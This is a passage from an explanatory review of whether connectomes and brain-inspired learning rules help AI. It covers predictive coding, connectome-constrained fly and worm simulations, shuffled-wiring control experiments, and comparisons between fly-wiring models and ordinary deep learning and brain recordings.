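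Predictive coding may also have an advantage in continual learning, where a system must learn new things without losing old ones. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues gave the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If the bear injures its ear and hears nothing, it should lower its expectation of the sound but not of the smell.

Suppose one middle unit predicts both sound and smell, and every activity and weight starts at 1. The new targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. One step of backpropagation, with a step size of 0.1, lowers the sound prediction to 0.81 but lowers the smell prediction to 0.90, because both depend on the weight into the middle unit. In predictive coding, the middle unit first settles at two-thirds, and the weight to the smell output then rises to compensate. After one step, the sound prediction is 0.92 and the smell prediction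 is 0.99. The sound prediction changes more slowly, but the smell prediction falls by less than a sixth as much as the sound prediction, compared with about half as much under backpropagation.

Song and colleagues found that networks whose activity settles before their weights change had less interference between tasks and learned better from small amounts of data. Their experiments used small networks, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold in a system the size of a language model.

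## How much a wiring diagram predicts

Nobody yet knows the brain's learning rule, but neuroscientists can measure its wiring. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. If an animal's abilities depend mostly on its wiring, a model built from its connectome should predict its neural activity and behavior. Biologists can test the value of anatomical detail by checking those predictions against real animals, without needing the model to compete with deep learning.

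### Forty years with the worm's map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections, traced by hand through thousands of electron microscope images. Volunteers in a project called OpenWorm have been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. Biologists have yet to accept any simulation as a working copy of the worm.

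In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the way its neurons affect one another. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, the responses often differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments on mutant worms showed that this was partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with.

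Modellers have done better by combining the wiring diagram with recordings of neural activity. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* cites a whole-brain worm model that is constrained by anatomy and fitted to neural data. In 2024 a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence connected a model of 136 worm neurons to a simulated body, which moved towards food in a zigzag much as a real worm does. The wiring diagram doesn't include the strengths of the connections, so the group had to train them to match recordings.

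### What a connectome omits

To make a connectome, researchers stain a dead brain with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the corrections for the first version of a whole fly brain took 33 person-years. The finished connectome is a table A whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

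A simulation also needs several things that this table lacks:

- how strongly each synapse acts, and after what delay
- whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, which researchers have to infer from other evidence
- how each cell responds to its input, including how fast its voltage leaks away and whether it spikes at all
- the effects of chemicals such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits respond
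- plasticity, meaning how synapses change with experience

Differences in signal delay, which a wiring diagram doesn't record, can reverse what a circuit does. Suppose a neuron receives excitation from point A in the visual field and inhibition from a neighbouring point B, and a moving edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between them. The excitation reaches the neuron at once, but the inhibition takes 50 milliseconds. An edge moving from A to B excites the neuron at time 0 and inhibits it at 100 milliseconds, so the neuron responds. An edge moving from B to A delivers both signals at 50 milliseconds, and they cancel. If the delays are swapped, the same connectome produces a neuron that responds only to movement from B to A.

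### Training a fly's visual system to detect motion

One way to find the missing values is to look for ones that make the circuit perform its function. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) did this for the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion.

A fly's eye consists of several hundred repeated units, and much of the circuitry behind it repeats in matching columns. The team first combined detailed maps of small regions into one standard wiring pattern for 64 cell types, then repeated it across 721 columns. This gave a network of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

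Each neuron then got a simple equation for its voltage V:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · σᵢⱼ · Nᵢⱼ · max(Vⱼ, 0) + inputᵢ

The number of synapses, N, comes from the connectome. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes from separate measurements of which signalling molecules and receptors the cells produce. The time constant τ, the resting voltage R and the strength of a single synapse α were unknown. The team assumed that cells of the same type share τ and R, and that α is the same for every connection between the same two types. Ten synapses from one type to another are therefore twice as strong as five. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

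The team then trained those unknown numbers on a motion-detection task. They fed video from a computer-animated film into the model's light-sensing cells, and a small additional network used the activity of later cells to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. This network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion without the fly circuit. Backpropagation through time adjusted all the unknown numbers to reduce the error in the estimates. A fly almost certainly doesn't learn this way, but the researchers only needed a method that could find workable numbers.

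They repeated the training to get 50 models with the same wiring and different trained values, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. The training used no recordings from real neurons. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's two main families of motion-detecting neurons, respond selectively to direction, and predicted that the cells feeding them do not. T4 neurons in the model combined fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point, as they do in the animal.

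The predictions weren't perfect. For example, in the best group of models, one type of input cell, Tm4, responded to a flash with the wrong sign. But the result is impressive for models that had never been fitted to a neural recording, and they also made predictions for cell types that nobody had yet tested.

The team then removed information to find out what had made the predictions accurate. With the full wiring and random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but it predicted direction poorly. This makes sense because direction depends on timing, which a connectome doesn't contain. Models given only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly even after training.

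### How far wiring narrows the possibilities

The solution varied across the 50 models. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward movement. They did so in some of the models, but in others they responded to downward movement or had no preferred direction. The average task error was 5.297 for the models with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the direction reversed, a difference of less than half a percent. A model can therefore do the task almost equally well with its T4c neurons tuned to the wrong direction.

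The reversed models also swapped the preferences of two types of inhibitory cell, Mi4 and Mi9, so each responded to the change in light that the other should detect. Measuring T4c in a living fly is enough to rule out these models, which also settles the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9. But someone who trained a single model and trusted its explanation could get the mechanism backwards. *FlyHack* (2026) examines how much the explanations drawn from the model depend on the choice of ensemble member, intervention or comparison model.

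Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because real neurons connect to relatively few others, which leaves fewer ways to perform a task. To test this, they built artificial networks that classified handwritten digits, to stand in for brains. They copied the connections, but not their strengths, into a second set of networks, trained these on the digits, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding even noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

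Those artificial networks had no loops, but most brain circuits have them. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied networks with loops in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used one network as the "teacher", standing in for a real brain, and gave a "student" network the teacher's connection strengths but not its cell properties. Students trained to produce the teacher's output often did so with quite different internal activity. Even the exact strength of every connection, which is more than any connectome provides, did not determine the neurons' activity.

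When the student had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons usually came to behave like the teacher's. A connectome is therefore much more useful when researchers also have some recordings from the living circuit.

### Feeding and grooming without training

Some behaviour is simple enough to predict with hardly any of the information that a wiring diagram lacks. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly with more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Mineault, who calls this kind of model a "YOLO sim", explains that every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and other properties. The strength of each connection was its synapse count, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a single constant that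 the team found by trial and error.

The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons and recorded which other neurons became active. This correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that the flies need to start feeding. The team also activated neurons in the model's feeding region to predict which would make motor neurons fire, then confirmed the predictions by activating the same neurons with light in living flies. When they stimulated the model's touch-sensing neurons, activity spread to the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

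The same simple neurons fail badly in the visual system. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), the documentation of a hobbyist's simulation, traces the loss of visual signal to the early visual system, where many of a fly's cells never spike and instead pass on small, continuous changes in voltage. In a model made entirely of spiking neurons, these cells go silent, and the neurons that should carry visual information to the rest of the brain fire at the same low rate regardless of the camera input. In another circuit, of about 410 cells, any moderately strong input makes the cells fire 400 times a second indefinitely, because a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no mechanism to reduce its firing after sustained activity. Lappalainen and colleagues had avoided the loss of visual signal by using non-spiking cells.

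### A complete male fly, brain and nerve cord

A brain map alone can't show how a fly moves its legs, because the neurons that control them are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, a collaboration led by the Janelia Research Campus and Google published the connectome of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system in *Cell*. The abstract of *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2026) reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes Google's count of 125 million synaptic connections.

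The collaboration also compared the male's brain with a female's. It found 7,205 cell types that were alike in both sexes, 114 that differed, 262 that existed only in the male and 69 only in the female. About 94% were alike, which suggests that a map of one fly is a fairly good guide to another. Comparable connectomes for larger brains are still a long way off.

Simulations of the nerve cord have already identified a small circuit that can generate a rhythm in the leg muscles' motor neurons. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) activated the simulated neurons that carry commands down from the brain, to find which ones would produce this rhythm. DNg100, already known as a command neuron for walking, had the strongest effect. The team then removed neurons from the simulation until only a minimal rhythm-generating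 circuit remained, with two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

Public attention has gone mostly to simulations with a body. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he credited the fly's "91% behavior accuracy" to the connections, their synapse counts, their excitatory or inhibitory signs, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In the company's video, the simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean off dust and begins to eat.

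Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more careful account and did not repeat the 91% figure. The brain was Shiu's model with about 140,000 neurons. The body was an existing simulation called NeuroMechFly, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals to the brain and commands back to the body.

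Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned those commands into steps. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain. Eon used only a handful of them, and chose by hand how strongly each brain neuron should affect speed or turning. The team had also connected Lappalainen's visual model, but described its effect on the fly's behaviour as "decorative".

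So the brain model could influence when the fly walked, groomed and ate, but the trained controllers determined how it walked. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, a co-author of Lappalainen's study, says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

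In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulated fly body to the connectome of a worm, *C. elegans*. The connectome received signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network trained with deep reinforcement learning translated the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The team concluded that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". A realistic walk is therefore almost no evidence that a simulated brain is right, unless the same training fails with the wrong brain.

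### A body connected muscle by muscle

In November 2026 a team including Mason McGill of Janelia, another co-author of Lappalainen's study, presented a more careful model at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. Xu (2026) describes it in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movement"). The team reconstructed the fly's body and movements from high-resolution images, then connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also connected thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons.

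The model combines this anatomy with machine learning, extending the method that had worked for vision. When the researchers cued the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn. This is better evidence than Eon's video because the researchers compared the model's neural activity with recordings from living flies, as well as watching the digital fly walk.

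### Flies playing Doom and Minecraft

Within days of the male connectome's release, programmers had connected it to video games. *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* ("Complete neural map of a male fly released, and a digital fly enters the world of games"; AppSo, 2026) describes a Minecraft fly made by Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech. Events in the game stimulate its simulated neurons, whose activity affects whether it flies, grooms or looks for food. Smith supplied the rules that connect the measured wiring to the game.

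The software engineer Alex Wormuth used each frame of Doom to stimulate sensory neurons and mapped neural activity to the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program also stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. *Fly Rig Anatomy* reports that the program feeds an extra constant current into an early stage of the visual system, but the neurons Wormuth had chosen as biological outputs still did not fire in response to the picture. *Fly Rig Anatomy*, a hobbyist's project, got visual signals through by replacing the first stages of the fly's vision with an ordinary motion-detection algorithm and feeding its results to the T4 and T5 neurons.

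Mineault looked for the source code of these projects and found that most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, where programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or used backpropagation to change the connectome itself.

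### Where the trained parts go

The main simulations differ in what biologists measured, what an algorithm trained and what the modellers chose:

| Model | Measured | Trained | Chosen by the modellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion vision (Lappalainen and colleagues) | Wiring; signs of connections | Cell timing, resting voltages, synapse strengths | The task; simplified equations for cells |
| Feeding and grooming (Shiu and colleagues) | Wiring | Nothing | Identical properties for all neurons; one overall synapse strength |
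| Fly with a body (Eon Systems) | Brain wiring; body shape | Walking controllers; visual model | Which neurons affect which movements, and how strongly |
| Worm brain in a fly body (Brunton and colleagues) | Worm wiring; fly body | Network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs | The combination of a worm's brain with a fly's body |
| Body and nerve cord (McGill and colleagues) | Wiring; body; links to muscles and sense organs | Machine-learning model of how the circuits behave | The cues to walk left or right |

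Shiu's model shows that wiring and a few assumptions can predict some simple reflexes. Models that predict more rely on deep learning to fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out. In Lappalainen's model, the 734 trained values belong to identified types of neuron, so biologists can test them one by one. The digital sphinx puts a flexible trained network between the brain and the legs, which can compensate for almost any mistake in the brain.

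Flies are also well suited to this method. Mineault notes that their brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that wiring accounts for much of what their neurons do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

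## Whether real wiring beats shuffled wiring

A simulated fly can walk even with a worm's connectome, so good performance alone doesn't show that the wiring helped. To test whether it did, researchers shuffle the connectome's connections, keep everything else the same, and see whether the shuffled network does worse after training on the same task. If it does, the real wiring has supplied a useful inductive bias, meaning structure present before training that makes the task easier to learn. Several groups ran this test in 2026 and got conflicting results, partly because they shuffled and trained their networks in different ways.

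### How to shuffle a connectome

A program can make a rewired control by repeatedly swapping connections between neurons. For example, in a chain of four neurons, A→B→C→D, A detects a smell and D moves a leg. The program picks A→B and C→D and exchanges their targets, which gives A→D and C→B. Each neuron still sends and receives as many connections as before. The number of connections a neuron has is its degree, so this is called a degree-preserving swap. The program repeats it many times, rejecting any swap that would duplicate an existing connection.

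A weaker control keeps only the total number of neurons and connections, and places each connection at random. This can make a connectome look better than it is. The male fly connectome has about 153 connections per neuron on average, but some neurons have far more and others far fewer. With random placement, nearly every neuron would receive between 115 and 190, and there would be no highly connected hubs. The real wiring might then outperform the random wiring only because it has hubs, which an engineer could add without a connectome.

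Early work often used the weaker kind of control. *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network* (Morra, 2022) put fly wiring into a network in which only the output is trained and the internal connections stay fixed. The fly version predicted a chaotic signal more accurately or more consistently than a standard random network. This comparison left open whether the fly's particular arrangement of connections had helped.

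Degree-preserving swaps have a problem too, because they can create shortcuts. In the four-neuron example, the swap cuts the path from A to D from three steps to one and leaves B and C signaling only to each other. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, measured the same effect in simulated animals controlled by a connectome. In the real wiring, 0.012% of the smell neurons' output went directly to the neurons that carry commands to the body. Standard shuffling raised that share to about 10.6% and cut the median path between the two groups from three synapses to one. Animals with real wiring did worse than shuffled ones, but the average gap nearly vanished when Park used controls that left the sensory and motor connections alone. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome also improved its performance.

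### Addition, a small language and walking

The best result for real wiring comes from Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They trained one strength for each of the 25.6 million neuron-to-neuron connections in the male fly connectome. They ignored synapse counts and whether each neuron excites or inhibits, so the network kept only the fly's pattern of which neurons connect to which. They shuffled the control networks with five swaps per connection, which left only about 0.6% of the original connections in place.

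One task was adding two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. The networks trained on 3,584 sums and were tested on 792 new ones. The team kept reversed pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 together in either the training set or the test set, so a network couldn't pass by memorizing the reversed sum. The real wiring averaged 92.77% accuracy over four training runs, and three rewired networks averaged 67.93% over eight. The worst run with real wiring scored 78.79%, above the best rewired run at 72.47%.

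The other task used a vocabulary of 100 words. The network received signals, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another, through neurons that serve a real fly's legs. It then read the question "What did I feel?" and had to describe the events. The test used 192 pairs of scenes in which the same two events happened in opposite orders. The network passed a pair only if it rated both correct descriptions above both mismatched ones. Four ratings can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of them pass, so guessing would score 16.67%.

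The real wiring scored 61.59% and the rewired networks 44.17%, averaged over four choices of which neurons carried words in and out. With one of those choices, the team tested 20 rewired networks, and the best scored 58.85% against 71.35% for the real wiring. The real wiring led by an average of 26 percentage points with that choice and by 12 to 16 points with the other three. The smaller leads are probably a better guide, because the team had developed its training settings on the choice that produced the largest lead.

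It is unclear why the real wiring did better. In the fly, about 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. The shuffled networks also had much shorter paths from the leg neurons to the output, as in Park's experiment, but here the shorter paths did not make them outperform the real wiring. Cho and colleagues suggest testing controls that preserve two-way connections, communities or path lengths. If a control with enough two-way connections did as well as the real wiring, an engineer could use that property without copying the rest of the connectome.

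Walking is closer to what a fly's brain evolved for. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a female fly's brain connectome to control a simulated body. They kept the wiring fixed and trained a set of properties for each neuron, a small network shared by all neurons, and the input and output stages. The model first imitated an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning.

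At the highest turning rate, the body's direction was off by an average of 8.29 degrees with the real wiring, 13.55 degrees with the rewired control, and 125.36 degrees with a plain random graph. Comparing the real wiring only with the random graph, a weaker control, would have made it look about 15 times as accurate.

The rewired control was also at a disadvantage unrelated to its wiring, because all its connections had the same strength. The real connectome kept its synapse counts and its excitatory and inhibitory signs. When Jin and colleagues gave the real connectome equal strengths too, its error rose to 11.00 degrees, so the arrangement of connections accounts for about half of the original 5.26-degree lead. That is still a clear advantage, and the real wiring with equal strengths also beat the rewired control in the three easier walking conditions.

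### When the control inherits the wrong settings

A comparison can also mislead if the values missing from the wiring diagram suit one network better than the other. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) showed this with the motion-vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues. The task was to identify the direction of a moving edge.

Dhiman first started both the connectome and a plain random graph from values trained on the connectome. After five more training steps, the connectome's error score was 0.514 and the random graph's was 0.698. When Dhiman gave both networks the same random starting values instead, the random graph did better by 0.002. The connectome averaged 0.5155 and five degree-preserving controls averaged 0.5172, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs.

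This experiment had two serious limits. Dhiman compared the networks after only five and ten training steps, whereas the original model had trained for about 250,000. The rewired controls had only about 0.17 swaps per connection, compared with five in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the original wiring stayed in place.

Incomplete shuffling can't explain the whole result, because the plain random graph kept almost none of the fly's wiring and still matched the connectome's performance. The short training could explain it, since networks that have barely begun to learn may not yet differ. Dhiman's experiment is therefore good evidence that inherited starting values can create a false advantage, but weak evidence about how the networks would compare after full training.

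A mirrored connectome makes the bias easier to see. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, reversed the direction of every connection's offset across the fly's visual field, effectively rotating the network by 180 degrees. The mirrored network should be able to detect motion almost as well as the original, and Liu calculated a solution that came within 0.07 of the original's error. But with values trained on the real wiring, the mirrored network had a typical error of 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the original and 5.74 for a network with scrambled connection patterns. After 20,000 further training steps, the mirrored network still did worse than the scrambled one in all five models tested.

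### Three ways to tune a model

Liu distinguishes three ways of choosing the unmeasured values. Suppose a model has one such value, the excitability of its neurons, and the two wirings score as follows:

| | Low excitability | High excitability |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A modeller who adjusts excitability until the real wiring works will choose the low value. If both networks use that value, the real wiring leads by 0.3. If the modeller tunes each network separately, the shuffled one can use the high value, and the lead falls to 0.1. But if recordings from living flies show that excitability is high, both networks must use the high value, and the real wiring trails by 0.3.

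Liu modelled the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that links smells with reward or punishment. The model learned 60 odours in sequence, and Liu tested how well it remembered them. In one control, Liu shuffled the connections from the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, to its output neurons. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher than the shuffled wiring, whether Liu tuned the model on the real wiring or tuned each network separately. It scored 0.09 lower when Liu restricted the tuning to values consistent with recordings from flies.

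The result depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to the α′β′ subtype. This subtype makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells, and biologists have found it to be the most excitable, so Liu required its share of the active cells to be above 17.7%. More recent imaging implies a share of about 44%. At around that level, the model with real wiring remembered odours no better than chance, while shuffled versions learned in about a third of the settings tried. Real flies can learn smells, so this points to a fault in the model rather than in the fly's wiring.

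Other advantages remained. The real mushroom body largely separates the dopamine neurons that signal reward from those that signal punishment. This arrangement outperformed a control that mixed them by 0.22 when Liu tuned the model on the real arrangement, by 0.40 when Liu tuned each arrangement separately, and by 0.22 when the recordings restricted the model's values.

The real wiring also did better than shuffled wiring in the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which the position of an active patch represents the direction the fly is facing. Liu tried 400 combinations of unmeasured values. Without visual input, the real circuit kept the patch in place in 42% of them, and fully rewired circuits never did. The real circuit still did better when Liu tuned each circuit separately. There were no suitable measurements for the third method.

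Liu measured the bias by labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. Tuning on that network gave it a false average lead in all six types of shuffle, ranging from about 0.02 to 0.18. In one compass comparison, this bias accounted for more than two-fifths of the real wiring's apparent lead.

The compass result also depends on how much else the modeller can train. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an experiment that trained each version of the circuit separately. With the real wiring, the error in holding a heading was typically 1.7 degrees, lower than in 24 of 30 degree-preserving controls. A network with no real advantage would rank that high about 23% of the time. When the circuit had to keep track of turns, all 30 controls did better than the real wiring.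 Liu notes that shuffled circuits trained this way can hold a heading without the ring of activity that the fly's circuit uses.

In the same experiment, shuffling 25% to 60% of the compass wiring impaired the compass more than shuffling as much of it as possible. A lightly shuffled control such as Dhiman's may therefore not be a milder version of a fully shuffled one.

### Human connectomes and generic networks

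Researchers have run similar tests with human brains, although at much lower resolution. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to estimate how strongly each pair of 83 regions in an adult brain connects. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only its output. The main task was to reproduce a signal generated by a formula that uses the last ten steps.

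Shuffling this kind of connectome changes two things at once: which regions connect, and which connections are strong. To separate them, the team left the real connections in place but reassigned their strengths as the shuffle would, averaging over at least 25 attempts. For 200 adults, measured in standard deviations of the rewired networks' scores, the lead divides as follows:

total lead (0.98) = lead from wiring (0.70) + lead from the placement of strengths (0.28)

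Placement therefore accounted for 28% of the advantage with this control, and 56% and 75% with two others. Wiring gave a small but fairly consistent advantage across people.

The lead from wiring was larger in newborns, averaging 2.28 standard deviations across 524 infants, and hardly varied with how long the infants had spent in the womb. Bertamini and colleagues also tested small-world graphs, which have tight local groups with short paths between them. To make one, a programmer arranges points in a ring, connects each to its neighbours and redirects a few connections at random. With matching size and connection strengths, these graphs beat the newborn connectomes by 0.89 standard deviations under one kind of shuffle and roughly equalled them under another, so the newborns' lead may be weaker evidence for useful innate structure than it looks.

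Whatever helped the newborn networks was therefore simple enough for a short program with no brain data to produce. The advantage also depended on how the team trained the output. With slightly stronger regularisation, a standard method of discouraging large weights, the newborn networks' lead over degree-preserving controls was no longer statistically significant.

Some researchers start by borrowing only general properties of the cortex. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes small networks that did better on three simple decision tasks when their training took account of cortical distances and connections. This is a promising way to find out which properties matter, but it does not require a faithful copy of the cortex.

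Alternatively, evolution may have arranged the fly's wiring to save material. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) trained a fly connectome to distinguish circles from stars. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network whose connections could be rewired over any distance reached 70%. The real wiring did beat two controls that preserved the distribution of connection lengths, but the team made only one network of each kind, so luck may have affected the ranking.

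Long connections in a fly's brain take energy and space. A computer needs no extra resources just because two simulated neurons are far apart, so an AI engineer has little reason to limit wiring length, even if the fly has the best possible wiring for a given total length.

### Comparisons with ordinary deep learning

If a connectome outperforms a shuffled version of itself, the arrangement of connections contributes to that network's performance. To be useful to an engineer, the connectome also has to outperform the network the engineer would otherwise use.

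In *What Survives on Real Drawings* (Kuklev, 2026), a fly visual model did better with its real wiring than with shuffled wiring, but removing the circuit improved the result further. The task was to match shading patterns on architectural drawings to the drawing's legend. The fly model had already been trained on motion, and every competing network received the same 721 samples of each image. The real wiring scored 0.857, and a degree-preserving shuffled control scored 0.539. The signals from the model's light receptors, without the rest of the circuit, scored 0.891, and a small convolutional network trained on the task scored 0.959.

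The table shows how the connectomes compared with rewired controls and with the other baselines in these studies:

| Task and measure | Real wiring | Shuffled control | Baselines without a connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, accuracy (Cho and colleagues) | 92.77% | 67.93% | Always giving the same answer: 0.51% |
| Small language, accuracy (Cho and colleagues) | 61.59% | 44.17% | Fully connected recurrent network: 8.72% |
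| Walking with fast turns, error (Jin and colleagues) | 8.29° | 13.55° | Standard layered network: 13.90°; random graph: 125.36°; spiking network: 125.73° |
| Walking, average reward (Jin and colleagues) | 334 | Not given | Five standard graph-network designs: 43 to 145 |
| Moving edges, error score (Dhiman) | 0.5155 | 0.5172 | Random graph: about 0.002 better than the connectome |
| Motion in video, error (Liu) | 5.25 | 5.74 | Predicting no motion: 5.77 |
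| Newborn connectomes, lead in standard deviations (Bertamini and colleagues) | 2.28 | 0 by definition | Small-world graph: 0.89 higher in a smaller matched sample |
| Circles and stars, accuracy (Correig-Fraga and colleagues) | 64% | 70% with free rewiring | None |
| Shading patterns, accuracy (Kuklev) | 0.857 | 0.539 | Trained convolutional networks: 0.959 to 0.966; receptors alone: 0.891; hand-designed features: 0.691 to 0.802; large pretrained image models: 0.757 to 0.804 |

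Bertamini and colleagues tested two further kinds of artificial graph. The first, which connected nearby points, did worse than the newborn connectomes under one shuffle and matched them under the other. The second, built from separate communities, did worse under both. On a memory test, an ordinary random network with one-way connections and both positive and negative strengths beat the adult connectomes by a wide margin. Most of the gap came from the one-way connections, which brain scans of this type cannot identify.

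The recurrent network in the language test was a weak baseline. It had about as many trainable connections as the fly network but only 5,058 units, and it used the same training settings. It scored below chance, so it had not learned the task. A network can score below chance here by choosing the same description whatever the input, which always counts as a failure. Cho and colleagues did not test a transformer, and they did not test any ordinary network on addition.

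Jin and colleagues' result is more impressive, because their connectome model beat a standard layered network in all four walking conditions. But the controller that provided the demonstrations was also a standard layered network, and the comparison did not include its error. To fit on one GPU, the five graph networks had to describe each neuron's state with only 4 to 16 numbers, while the connectome model used 32. The connectome model also needed more memory and computation per step than the layered network.

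In Kuklev's tests, simulated scanning noise lowered the fly model's score by 0.03 and those of three convolutional networks by 0.08 to 0.19. The score from the receptor signals alone fell by only 0.003, so the fly's wiring was not the source of this robustness. On 14 real drawings, a fly model with 1,876 trained values scored 0.505 for finding walls, while a convolutional network with 367,073 scored 0.415. But which type of model did better depended on the source of the wall labels, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion.

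These tasks are all tiny by current AI standards. The addition task has 101 possible answers. The language model trained on four million words and symbols, while Alibaba used about nine million times as many for Qwen3. Its sentences came from fixed templates, and it rarely detected changes in the speed of an event. Nobody has yet shown that a connectome's advantage over a shuffled control persists, let alone grows, on tasks where deep learning is strong.

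The connectome did badly in the closest test against an ordinary network of similar trainable size. Kuklev trained a model based on the whole male fly connectome to find walls in computer-generated plans, and compared it with a convolutional network that had almost the same number of trained values, about 23,000. The connectome model's overlap with the correct walls was 0.619, against 0.905 for the convolutional network, which did better on all 256 test plans. The convolutional network trained in under three minutes, while the connectome model took just over two hours.

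## Whether deep learning already does what the cortex does

The convolutional network that beat the fly connectome at finding walls has a design based partly on studies of the visual cortex. If training makes such networks work much as the cortex does, the brain-based approach succeeded in its principles and failed only in its details. If not, researchers may still find a different and perhaps better learning algorithm in the brain. Neuroscientists have tried to settle the question by comparing trained networks with brain recordings from people and monkeys.

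### Comparing a network with a brain

A researcher shows the same pictures to a monkey and a network and records how strongly each neuron and each artificial unit responds. Neurons and units don't come in matching pairs, so the researcher looks for a weighted sum of the units' responses that reproduces each neuron's response. Suppose one unit responds to curves and another to fur. A neuron fires 10 times a second for a picture that fully activates only the curve unit, and 4 times a second for one that fully activates only the fur unit. The fitted weights are 10 and 4, and they predict a rate of 7 for a new picture that activates both units at half strength.

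Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, write the general method as:

minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X holds the network's activity, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. Y holds the brain recordings for the same pictures, and W holds the weights. As in the calculation of Spaun's connections, λ keeps the weights small. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new pictures. For example, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fit the weights on 90% of their pictures and test them on the other 10%. The map can only form weighted sums of features the network already has, so a good score means those features carry much of the same information as the neurons.

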